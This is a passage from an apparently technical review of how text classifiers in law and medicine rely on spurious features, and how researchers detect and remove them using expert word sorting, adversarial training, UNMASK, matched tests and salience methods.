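The length of the facts section also predicts the outcome. Court staff draft this section during the proceedings and finalise it only after the decision, and a complaint that arrived too late needs little description. Strictly, a confounder influences both the text and the outcome, but the researchers also include cases like this one, where the outcome may influence the text. A classifier can therefore score well on finished judgments and do worse on pending cases, which have no finalised facts section yet.

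The respondent state, the government the applicant complains about, is predictive for a different reason. Applicants bring certain complaints mainly against a few governments, so the state's identity correlates with particular articles and outcomes. A judge should not find a violation because of the country involved. However, some relevant facts are also concentrated in particular states (the paper's example is prison overcrowding), so removing every trace of the state could remove some relevant content.

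A newer collection, LexGLUE, contains only admissible cases and records which of ten articles the applicant alleged and which the court found violated. It avoids the problem of the stock sentence, but its outcomes are skewed by article. The court found a violation in 85% of cases where applicants alleged a breach of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and in 31% where they alleged a breach of Article 14, on discrimination. A classifier can do well by identifying the article at issue and assuming the usual result. The researchers therefore added a task in which the model receives the alleged articles and only has to predict which ones the court found violated.

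### Asking an expert which words matter

The researchers trained small decision trees to find predictive words that nobody had suspected. Each tree predicts the outcome by checking, in up to three steps, which words the text contains. After training each tree, they recorded the words it used and removed them from the data before training the next. Without this removal, a few strong words such as "represented" would hide the weaker ones.

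A filter excluded words that were too rare to matter. It scored each word *t* and label *y* by local mutual information:

LMI(*t*, *y*) = *p*(*t*, *y*) × log [*p*(*t* | *y*) / *p*(*t*)]

The logarithm measures how much more common the word is in cases with that label than in all cases. Multiplying by *p*(*t*, *y*), how often the word and label occur together, lowers the score of rare words.

One of the researchers, an expert on the court, then sorted the words. For the task of predicting any violation, she marked eight as legally irrelevant: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Sorting a word list takes far less time than marking up whole judgments.

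She counted a word as relevant only if it could form part of legal reasoning by itself. Some of her decisions are debatable. She rejected "religious" because restrictions connected with religion can arise under several articles. She also rejected "arrested" and "detained" as irrelevant to predicting which articles the court found violated, although Article 5 protects people against unlawful detention. The paper acknowledges that another expert might divide the words differently.

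The method also works less well when many words carry the same information. Removing words barely reduced the trees' accuracy in predicting the alleged articles, because the trees used other words about the same topics instead.

### Removing the signal by adversarial training

Adversarial training changes how a model learns, unlike activation steering, which changes the internal calculations of a finished model. An extractor *F* turns the text *x* into a list of numbers, and a classifier *C* predicts the label *y* from those numbers. The researchers added small networks called discriminators. Each discriminator *D*ₖ predicts one unwanted feature *y*ₖ from the same numbers. One predicts the respondent state, another the approximate length of the text, and another which of the words rejected by the expert appear in the text.

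The discriminators learn to make as few errors as possible. The extractor and classifier learn to minimise:

*L*(*C*(*F*(*x*)), *y*) − Σ λₖ *L*(*D*ₖ(*F*(*x*)), *y*ₖ)

Here *L* measures the size of an error, and λₖ sets how strongly the training suppresses each feature. Because of the minus sign, the extractor improves when the classifier does well and the discriminators do badly. A gradient reversal layer lets all the parts train together by passing the numbers to a discriminator unchanged but reversing the correction that comes back to the extractor. Ideally, the discriminators can only guess, because the numbers no longer contain useful information about the state, the length or the rejected words.

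### What removal did to accuracy and agreement

The researchers compared each model's highest-scoring paragraphs with those that experts had marked as relevant, using at most 50 cases per task. They scored each word with integrated gradients, a method that estimates its contribution to the output, and combined the scores by paragraph. If an expert had marked five paragraphs, for example, the researchers took the model's top five and calculated the share that the expert had also marked. The table compares the original models with models trained without paragraph numbers and with all three discriminators.

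| Task | Macro F1, original | Macro F1, corrected | Agreement, random paragraphs | Agreement, original | Agreement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 81.2% | 81.5% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| Articles alleged | 68.4% | 66.8% | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| Articles violated | 58.8% | 58.1% | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Articles violated, given the allegations | 68.2% | 69.3% | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% |

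The original models agreed with the experts little more than random selection would. The corrections raised agreement by about four to six points, partly because they deleted the paragraph numbers. The discriminators significantly improved agreement on three of the four tasks compared with deleting the numbers alone. Each agreement figure has a standard error of about three points, so the exact gains are uncertain.

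F1 changed by less than two points on every task, so the correction was hardly noticeable from F1 alone. F1 also doesn't measure which features the corrected models used instead. The experts had not marked more than half of these models' top paragraphs, and the researchers suspect that the models had partly shifted to other spurious features. Inserting "represented" again to see whether the corrected models still changed their predictions would be a more direct check, but the paper reports no such test.

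### A square bracket and five articles

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, tested Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal documents, on cases from the same court. In one case, the model predicted no violation, but changing a single opening square bracket made it predict violations of Articles 5, 9, 10, 11 and 14, which cover liberty, religion, expression, assembly and discrimination. In another case, the word "the" determined whether it predicted a violation of Article 5.

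Chen and colleagues ran a broader test of how often such changes affect predictions by masking punctuation marks throughout the test cases. This changed 0.18% of Legal-BERT's predictions about violated articles, compared with 3.6% for BigBird and 8.4% for Longformer, two models designed for long documents. However, the paper's text claims that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.4% of Legal-BERT's judgments.

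The figures may differ because the small one is a share of individual edits and the large one is a share of cases. Suppose a case has 100 punctuation marks, and masking any one of them has an independent 0.18% chance of changing the prediction. In about 16% of cases, at least one mark would change it. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so this is only a guess, but an auditor should report both rates. The rate per edit estimates the effect of a random slip, and the rate per case shows how many cases someone could change by searching for the right mark.

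Chen and colleagues also listed the 5% of words and punctuation marks that most affected Legal-BERT's output. Most were punctuation or common words such as "the", roughly in proportion to their frequency in the training cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a random 5% of the text would also be mostly commas and common words.

Their correction used software that extracts who did what to whom, and increased the model's attention to those words. It raised Legal-BERT's micro F1, which pools the predictions for all articles, from 72.3% to 73.8%. The share of predictions that changed when punctuation was masked fell only from 0.18% to 0.17%. They describe as a success a case in which the corrected model relied on "detention" instead of "the". But the expert in the deconfounding study had listed "detained" as a word without legal bearing. The two teams used closely related data but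 disagreed about whether a model should rely on such words.

### The distance between two proteins

A spurious feature doesn't have to be a word. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier that read summaries of biomedical papers using BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. For each pair of proteins, it decided whether the text described one as phosphorylating the other (attaching a phosphate group to it).

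After looking through BioBERT's predictions, they suspected that it relied on how close together the protein names were. They measured the shortest stretch of text that contained both names and a trigger word such as "interacts", along with features such as how often each name occurred. They trained a shallow decision tree on these measurements and the output of a simple word-count model. The tree never received the full text, so if it could still reproduce BioBERT's predictions, BioBERT might not be using much else.

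The table shows agreement as kappa.

| What the simple model tried to reproduce | Word counts only | Word counts, distance and related features |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels, test set | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| BioBERT's predictions, test set | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| BioBERT's confident predictions on new summaries | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Distance and the related features predicted the gold labels fairly well, and they predicted BioBERT's output even better. On the test set, 62.5% of BioBERT's phosphorylation predictions were correct, but when experts checked 30 of its confident predictions on new summaries, only 6 (20%) were correct.

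This does not prove that distance caused the errors. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they chose the features after examining the predictions they wanted to explain. On the new summaries, word counts alone reproduced most of BioBERT's output, so distance added little. On a second dataset, about chemicals and proteins, the extra features hardly helped (0.50 against 0.51 for the model's predictions on the test set). To establish the cause, someone would have to change the distance while keeping the meaning the same.

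### Matching, and what it means for intervening material

Elangovan and colleagues borrow a solution from clinical research. In a drug trial, researchers try to make the treated and untreated groups alike in everything except the drug. If the groups also differ in age, the researchers cannot tell whether the drug or age affected the outcome. One remedy, called matching, is to compare each treated patient with an untreated patient of similar age and health.

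One proposal for testing text classifiers is to pair each test example with another that differs in a small, controlled way. The classifier earns a point only if it labels both correctly. Elangovan and colleagues illustrate this with three pairs of short sentences but do not test it on a real model. In their illustration, a classifier that labels four of the six sentences correctly, but gets both right in only one pair, scores 67% by ordinary accuracy and 33% by matched scoring.

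A classifier that detects whether a note attributes a rash to a drug could ignore the meaning and output "yes" whenever fewer than ten words separate the mentions of the drug and the rash.

| Does the note blame the drug? | Words between drug and rash | Classifier's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| No | 3 | Yes | No |
| Yes | 30 | No | No |
| No | 30 | No | Yes |

If 90% of the notes in which the drug is blamed mention the two close together, and 90% of the others mention them far apart, this classifier is 90% accurate. On the four matched notes it is 50% accurate. If the two notes in each pair have the same distance but different correct answers, it never gets both right, so its matched score is zero.

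Inserting text between two pieces of relevant content moves them further apart, even if the text itself is harmless. An ordinary distractor test subtracts the flip rate for neutral filler, which can hide a classifier's reliance on distance. For example, if 22% of labels flip when a distractor is inserted between the mentions of a drug and a rash, and 20% flip when filler is inserted there, the difference is only two points, but the classifier is plainly unreliable. Testers should therefore report the filler's flip rate separately.

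They should also make a version of the note with the same filler before the first mention of the drug. This version is as long as the one with filler between the drug and the rash, but it keeps the original distance between them. If labels flip much more often when the filler comes between the two, distance is a likely cause, although the filler may also break up a sentence or move the drug and rash into different parts of a long input.

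### UNMASK step by step

Elangovan and colleagues had to think of distance before they could test for it. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the search and then checks each pattern with edits:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a true-or-false expression in code, such as whether a sentence contains "never", "no" or "not".
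2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs faulty code. The software merges patterns that have similar descriptions and occur in mostly the same examples.
3. On 70% of the examples, the software tests whether each pattern goes with each label.
4. It repeats the test on the other 30% and keeps the patterns that pass again. It ranks these by the strength of the association, how many examples with the label contain the pattern, and how often the pattern predicts the label correctly.
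5. It drops a pattern if the classifier, on examples that contain the pattern but have a different gold label, predicts the suggested label no more often than when the pattern is absent.
6. GPT-4o removes the remaining patterns from real examples without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.

The third step uses Fisher's exact test. It counts how many examples have both the pattern and the label, only one of them, or neither, and calculates how likely such a strong association would be if the two were unrelated. For natural language inference, UNMASK tested 172 patterns against three labels, or 516 combinations. If no pattern were really associated with a label, up to about 26 of these could still pass the usual 5% threshold.

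The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits this problem. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *i* for which:

*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (*i* / *m*) × 0.05

All combinations up to that rank pass. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries among them to 5% or less. A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, so that a tiny association does not pass just because the dataset is large.

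The last step measures the change in the classifier's probability for the suggested label *y*:

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | edited text) − *p*(*y* | original text)

In UNMASK, the classifier counts as using the pattern if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired *t*-test gives *p* < 0.01. One run for natural language inference cost about $10 in model fees.

### What UNMASK found

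The search narrowed 625 candidate patterns to ten. The table shows five of them. The changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Average change, in points | BERT uses it? | RoBERTa uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share over half their words | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
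| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Both contain absolute words, only one of them negative | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

The last pattern had the strongest association in the data, but the test did not show that either model used it. In the human-rights cases, the counts for "represented" give an odds ratio of about 10 for non-violation, and models did respond to that word. An auditor could not have determined from the odds ratios alone which of the two patterns affected a model.

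But the negative result for the last pattern is uncertain, because UNMASK had only 27 usable edits for it. Removing this pattern lowered the probability by about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed, so it might also have passed with more examples.

The positive results also need caution. UNMASK often removed several patterns at once, so the change in probability may overstate the effect of each. It also chose examples that already had the suggested label. A trained model is often nearly certain about such examples, so almost any rewording may lower its confidence. Comparing each edit with a paraphrase that keeps the pattern would show how much of the change comes from rewording alone. However, a human reviewer checked 100 edits and judged that 94 had kept the correct label.

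UNMASK can show that a model uses a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is irrelevant. UNMASK confirmed ten patterns in a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Most concerned race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic. But the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which many people would consider relevant. An expert review of the words, like the one in the human-rights study, would catch relevant patterns like this.

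Ravuru and Srivastava's datasets covered sentence pairs, online comments, film reviews, and people's preferences between chatbot answers, but no clinical or legal data. Some of the spurious features in the court data would be easy to write as expressions, such as a facts section that begins at paragraph 1. Writing style and general topic would be much harder to capture, and Ravuru and Srivastava list both among the things UNMASK misses. Removing a hospital's template from a discharge summary without losing clinical information would also be harder than rewording a sentence, and clinicians would have to check the result.

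### When removing one bias strengthens another

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, examined what a classifier uses instead once it has been trained to ignore a known spurious feature. They could not have known every spurious feature in real data, so they constructed six datasets in which they controlled the relevant content and two misleading cues.

One task was to decide whether two sentences had the same meaning, such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The first cue was a change of verb, with "like" appearing in pairs with the same meaning and "love" in pairs with opposite meanings. The second cue was whether the two sentences began with matching phrases. The developer in this scenario knows about the first cue and tries to remove it, but doesn't know about the second.

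They fine-tuned BERT with three correction methods. The simplest, reweighting, gives less weight to examples whose labels the known cue already predicts well. If the cue alone gives the correct label a probability of *p*, the example's weight is proportional to 1 − *p*. The second method, product of experts, trains the model alongside a simple predictor based on the cue, so the model gains little by learning the cue again. The third, confidence regularisation, trains the model to be less certain when the cue is present.

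The table shows how often the predictions matched the label that each cue suggested. A cue with no influence would score about 50%.

| Task | Known cue, before | Known cue, after reweighting | Hidden cue, before | Hidden cue, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 99% | 50% | 53% | 59% |
| Compare two sums | 98% | 50% | 61% | 90% |
| Test divisibility of sums | 98% | 50% | 69% | 100% |
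| Recognise synonyms | 90% | 49% | 75% | 100% |
| Apply "and" and "or" | 85% | 49% | 64% | 90% |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 92% | 47% | 73% | 100% |

Reweighting stopped the known cue from influencing the predictions, which is the usual standard for success, but the models relied more on the hidden cue in every task. Reweighting makes the known cue less useful during training without changing how useful the hidden cue is, so a model is likely to rely on the hidden cue when the real task is hard to learn.

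Ravichander and colleagues write that correcting for the known cue consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue. Product of experts did so in all six tasks, but confidence regularisation increased that reliance in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. Confidence regularisation also tended to remove less of the known cue's influence.

The corrections also did not reliably teach the models the task. Removing a misleading cue helps only if the model can learn the relevant content. On synonym pairs without either cue, accuracy was 67.6% before correction and between 66.6% and 70.1% after. On the pronoun task, it stayed near 50%, or chance. In a separate experiment where the known cue was the only one in the data, reweighting raised accuracy on comparing numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on the pronoun task remained close to chance.

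These datasets are simpler than court judgments or hospital notes and contain at most two misleading cues. Ravichander and colleagues found similar results with DeBERTa, a larger model, but did not test prompted language models. The experiments show that correcting one bias can lead a model to adopt another, but not how often this happens in medicine or law.

### Retesting a corrected classifier

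Every reweighted model in the table would have passed a retest that covered only the original distractor. The tester should also measure the model's reliance on other known cues before and after the correction, including cues the developer did not try to remove. For example, after a correction for "represented" in the human-rights classifier, the tester should run new tests on text length, the respondent state and the other words in the stock opening sentence.

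The auditor also needs cases in which no known cue favours the correct label, and directional tests that change the relevant content. If accuracy on those cases is still poor, the classifier has probably not learned the task, even if it now ignores the distractor. The auditor should also repeat the search for unknown features using the corrected classifier's own predictions. A decision tree trained to reproduce those predictions might show that "practising" or "lawyer" now predicts the classifier's output, as "represented" did before. The auditor can then edit those words to test whether the classifier uses them.

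Label quality also matters. When Ravichander and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a larger share of the synonym examples, models corrected by reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden cue. Hospital codes often omit diagnoses, and the human-rights dataset labels cases as non-violations when the court never examined the complaint. Developers who correct a classifier using such labels have particular reason to check which other cues it has learned.

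## Comparing what models use with what experts mark as relevant

Auditors can also look for distractors by using software to estimate which words most influenced a prediction, then having a doctor or lawyer check whether those words are relevant. If a classifier labels a patient's note as showing depression and the most influential words come from a sentence about her mother, the auditor can test that sentence as a distractor without having to guess it beforehand. The study that removed spurious features from human-rights classifiers similarly compared the models' top paragraphs with experts' markings.

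This comparison can go wrong because the software may pick out words that the classifier did not use, and experts may disagree about which words are relevant.

### Faithful and plausible highlights

Input salience scores estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. An extracted rationale is a selection of words or passages, often the highest-scoring ones, offered as the reason for the label. Software usually displays either one as highlights.

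A highlight is faithful if it marks the text the classifier used, and plausible if it marks text an expert would accept as a reason. Suppose a classifier labels a note as showing depression because of the ward's template, even though the note also records the patient's diagnosis. A faithful highlight would mark the template, which a clinician would reject as a reason. If the highlight marked the diagnosis instead, the clinician would accept it and miss the classifier's reliance on the template.

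There are many ways to calculate salience. Four are common for text classifiers:

| Method | How it scores a word |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The model represents the word as a list of numbers. The software measures how sharply the label's score responds to tiny changes in each number, then reduces the results to one value. |
| Gradient times input | It multiplies each of those responses by the number itself and adds up the products. |
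| Integrated gradients | It averages the responses over many steps between a blank text and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. |
| LIME | It hides random sets of words, records the predictions, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. |

Methods for highlighting the words that influenced a prediction can contradict one another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how four methods highlight the same film review for the same prediction by a BERT model. The word "eastwood" gets the highest score under the gradient method, the lowest under LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names in the reviews could not tell from these highlights whether it did.

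### Planting a shortcut to see which method finds it

To find out which methods are faithful, someone has to know what the model uses. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting shortcuts in the training data. They took two collections of film reviews and one of online comments, copied some of the texts, inserted made-up words into the copies and set the labels according to those words. The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

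- A single word decides the label.
- A word decides the label only if a second word is also present.
- Two words are present and their order decides the label.

They trained BERT and an older type of network, an LSTM, on each mixture. On test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the chance level. The planted words must therefore have been decisive. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less, so a developer checking only that accuracy would have missed the shortcuts.

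A method's precision is the share of its *k* highest-scoring words that were planted, averaged over the test texts, where *k* is the number of planted words in the shortcut. The table shows precision on the longer film reviews, which average about 200 words.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
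| Gradient, reduced by length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, reduced by averaging | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

No method was best for both networks. Taking the vector length of the responses worked very well for BERT but found only about half of the two-word shortcuts in the LSTM. Small technical choices also had large effects. The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how the software turns a list of numbers into one score. For integrated gradients on BERT, using padding instead of mask symbols for the blank text lowered precision on the one-word shortcut from 0.99 to 0.28.

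A method that finds a one-word shortcut may still miss one of the words in a two-word shortcut. This matters for clinical notes, where "mother" and "depression" may affect the label only in combination. Even if a method highlights both words, the scores don't show whether the model connected them correctly.

Bastings and colleagues recommend using the gradient's length when someone suspects that a BERT model relies on a simple combination of words. That advice is based on one training run per model, two-label tasks in English, and planted words that fully determined the label. Real distractors usually influence a prediction without fully determining it, and no one has shown that the ranking of methods holds for long hospital notes or for large prompted models.

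### Measuring faithfulness without a planted answer

Researchers often test what a classifier relies on by hiding parts of the text and measuring how its confidence changes. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*. They first had to correct the data, because the cases labelled as non-violations in the collection by Chalkidis and colleagues included inadmissible cases and some violations whose wording the original keyword search had missed. Only 652 of the 3,549 cases with that label in the training set were real non-violations.

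They built a new balanced set of 3,146 cases and fine-tuned Legal-BERT on it, with an F1 score of 0.77. For each rationale *R* in a text *x* with predicted label *ŷ*, they then asked whether the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction and whether the prediction weakens without it.

- Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *R*))
- Comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *R*))

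Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are then rescaled using the classifier's confidence on a blank text. Suppose the classifier's confidence in a violation is 0.90 for the whole case, 0.80 for the rationale alone, 0.70 for the case without the rationale, and 0.50 for a blank text. The whole case raises confidence by 0.40 over the blank text. The rationale alone raises it by 0.30, so sufficiency is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Removing the rationale from the case lowers confidence by 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

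The table compares two extraction methods with simpler ones. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that preserves the prediction on its own and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several salience methods on each case and keeps the rationale whose removal changes the model's output most.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, rationale only | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
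| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC looks the most faithful in the first two columns, but it is built to optimise the properties they measure. ISR is built to optimise only the second, and it clearly beats random selection only in that column. Attention weights do best in the third column and LIME in the fourth. In a further test, Namazov and colleagues deleted the highlighted words and retrained the classifier so that it could adapt to texts with gaps. Attention then did best, and ISR beat MaRC.

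In the first row, removing randomly chosen text lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, so a large drop after deleting a rationale is poor evidence for that rationale unless it exceeds the drop from random deletion. Random deletion is the baseline here, as neutral filler is in a distractor test.

### What a lawyer made of the rationales

Namazov and colleagues also tested plausibility. One legal expert marked the passages that supported a violation in ten cases, half on the right to a fair trial and half on private and family life. The expert read only the facts, but knew that the court had found a violation and under which article. A second expert then saw only the passages extracted by the first expert and by both methods, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one.

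ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. The first expert's passages did far better, although they were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183). The expert chose whole paragraphs that told the story in order, while ISR and MaRC mostly produced fragments that no lawyer could use, such as "agreement . 7 . on".

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an unreadable rationale may result from the extraction method rather than the classifier. A classifier could correctly rely on the mention of an eviction while the extraction method highlights the wrong five words of the sentence. Ten cases is also a very small sample, and the second expert did not judge any randomly selected passages as a baseline for MaRC's rationales.

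The fragments ISR highlights may still hint that the classifier relies on paragraph numbers. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, the only case printed in full, 14 of the 25 fragments include what appears to be a paragraph number. Deleting such numbers sharply lowered the accuracy of an earlier model trained on the older collection. The new data leaves out the inadmissible cases that made the numbers so predictive, and ISR's highlights are not very reliable, so the classifier may well ignore the numbers. Deleting them from the test cases and rerunning the classifier would be an easy way to check.

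Replacing the second expert with a language model did not work well. Llama 3.1 (2024) agreed with the expert about sufficiency with a kappa of 0.40, but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma 2 (2024) did no better than chance without worked examples. These are old models, and 30 sets of passages are too few to rank them.

### Lawyers also disagree with one another

Comparing a classifier with one expert makes sense only if another expert would mark roughly the same text. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two specialists in international human rights law marked the words they considered relevant to the outcome of European Court of Human Rights cases. The study found weak agreement between the two specialists and limited agreement between them and the best available models.

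Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a case file may describe an unlawful search three times, and two lawyers who rely on the same fact may mark different sentences. Other disagreements are about the law, like the earlier one over whether "detained" affects the outcome. Namazov and colleagues had four experts work through twelve pilot decisions in four rounds before they settled what it means for a passage to support a conclusion.

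Disagreement between experts also limits the score a good classifier can reach. If two lawyers each mark ten paragraphs of a judgment and agree on only five, a classifier whose top ten paragraphs include five of the first lawyer's agrees with her as much as the second lawyer does. The corrected models in the earlier human-rights study agreed with the experts on fewer than half of the paragraphs, but whether that is poor depends on how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

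Auditors can ask experts to sort words into those that could support the label, those that could not, and those on which experts might reasonably disagree. A distractor test should use only words from the second group.

### The right charge and the wrong person's crime

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) applies a similar division to criminal cases. Legal experts chose ten phrases from each case, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers sorted them into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden. Forbidden phrases mostly describe somebody else's conduct. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. When the model has to name Andy's crime, "bit" is relevant, "morning" is irrelevant and "with a shovel" is forbidden.

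Two legal language models, SaulLM and BAI-Law, gave acceptable answers (assault and intentional injury). To see how they got there, the researchers hid every possible combination of the ten phrases, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and recorded the model's score *v* for its answer each time. They then split the score into the effects of single phrases and of combinations. In its simplest form, the joint effect of phrases *a* and *b* is:

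*I*(*a*, *b*) = *v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(neither)

If the score for assault is 0 with neither phrase, 0.4 with "bit" alone, 0.5 with "slightly injured" alone and 1.2 with both, the combination adds 0.3 beyond what the phrases contribute separately. Salience scores miss joint effects like this one. The researchers count a joint effect as reliable if the combination contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. They also extract effects that need only one phrase of a group to be present, and divide each effect equally among the group's phrases.

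In Andy's case, reliable effects made up 41.5% of the total effect strength for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. Across four models and five collections of English and Chinese cases, more than half of the effects were unreliable.

Four of the ten phrases in Andy's case are relevant, so the baseline for these percentages is 40%, the score of a model whose single-phrase effects were spread evenly. The measure also ignores whether effects cancel out. For SaulLM, "death" lowered the score for assault by 1.04, while "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "injuring" by 0.19. Together these effects raise the score by only 0.08, but the measure adds their sizes and counts them as 2.16. According to the researchers, more than 60% of the effects cancelled one another in this way. They treat the cancellation as a sign of noise, though a model that processes the mention of Bob's shovel and then discounts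 it might produce the same pattern.

A simpler experiment in the same study is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the model's score is divided up. In a case where Andy is robbed, SaulLM answered "robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when the researchers made him a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's occupation has no bearing on whether he was robbed. The analysis had pointed to the occupation, and the edit confirmed that it affected the answer.

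### Automating the expert's judgement

Marking phrases by hand takes time, so Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, tried to automate it. Their program, TOKI, examines predictions already known to be correct and decides whether the classifier reached them through sensible words. It works in two stages:

1. It collects the words that influenced correct predictions in the training data, groups words with similar meanings, and keeps as keywords the groups that are close in meaning to the label's name.
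2. For a new prediction, it finds the influential words and checks whether each is closest to a keyword or to one of the rejected words. It accepts the prediction if the related words have at least as much total influence as the unrelated ones.

Tung and colleagues compared TOKI's verdicts with human judgements of about 8,000 predictions. The table shows results for the most accurate version of TOKI, which uses LIME to find influential words. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

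| Texts | Correct predictions | Unsound by human standards | Unsound ones missed | Sound ones rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and religious discussions | 358 | 13% | 36% | 3% | 79% |
| Posts about mental health | 1,945 | 38% | 23% | 6% | 89% |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 9% | 34% | 4% | 63% |
| Software problem reports | 2,232 | 2% | 31% | 4% | 28% |
| Six mixed collections | 245 | 8% | 26% | 6% | 50% |

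TOKI missed about a quarter to a third of the unsound predictions. It rarely rejected a sound one, but where unsound predictions were rare, most of its rejections were mistaken. A hospital could use it to choose notes for a clinician to review, but not to certify a classifier. The classifier's own confidence was a worse guide to whether a prediction was sound. Among the mental health posts, 23% of the correct predictions made with over 90% confidence were unsound.

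Human annotations are also a weak standard, because a highlight can match them without showing which words the model used. For the mental health posts, a prediction counted as sound if at least half of the ten words that the software highlighted lay in passages that annotators had marked. The researchers therefore tested whether TOKI could predict a highlight's plausibility, meaning its agreement with the annotators, and assumed its faithfulness to the model.

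A more basic limitation of TOKI for distractor tests is that it is least able to detect the distractors most likely to mislead a clinical classifier. It is suited to catching clues unrelated to the label, such as a mention of Christmas in a post about anxiety. But a classifier that relied on the sentence "Her mother takes sertraline for depression" would pass, because the words are closely related to depression and TOKI compares meanings without checking whose illness they describe.

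### Deleting words and inserting them

An example from Tung and colleagues shows how highlighted words can be tested. A classifier correctly labelled an Amazon book review as negative with 99.9% confidence. LIME's top words were "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers deleted some of these words, the classifier became 93% confident that the review was positive. They then worked "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review of a garage door part, and the prediction changed from 99% positive to 93% negative.

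Inserting a distractor is an invariance test of whether the classifier ignores irrelevant content, and deleting relevant content is a directional test of whether the classifier uses it. A classifier that recognised depression only from the ward's template would pass the first test if the distractor were a sentence about the patient's mother. It would fail the second because it would still find depression after the tester deleted the patient's diagnosis, symptoms and medication.

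A deletion test needs a control because removing any words makes a text unusual, which can change the classifier's prediction. Suppose the predicted probability of diabetes falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when a tester masks every mention of insulin in a note, and from 0.90 to 0.85 when the tester masks the same number of unrelated words in similar positions. Subtracting the second drop from the first leaves about 0.25 due to the insulin mentions. By repeating this for many notes and diagnoses, the tester can count how often the relevant words cause the larger drop.

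A small drop in performance after relevant text is deleted can be hard to interpret. If a note mentions insulin, metformin and a high blood sugar reading, a good classifier can still be right after any one of them is deleted. Testers should therefore also delete all the relevant content together and have clinicians confirm that the remaining text no longer supports the label.

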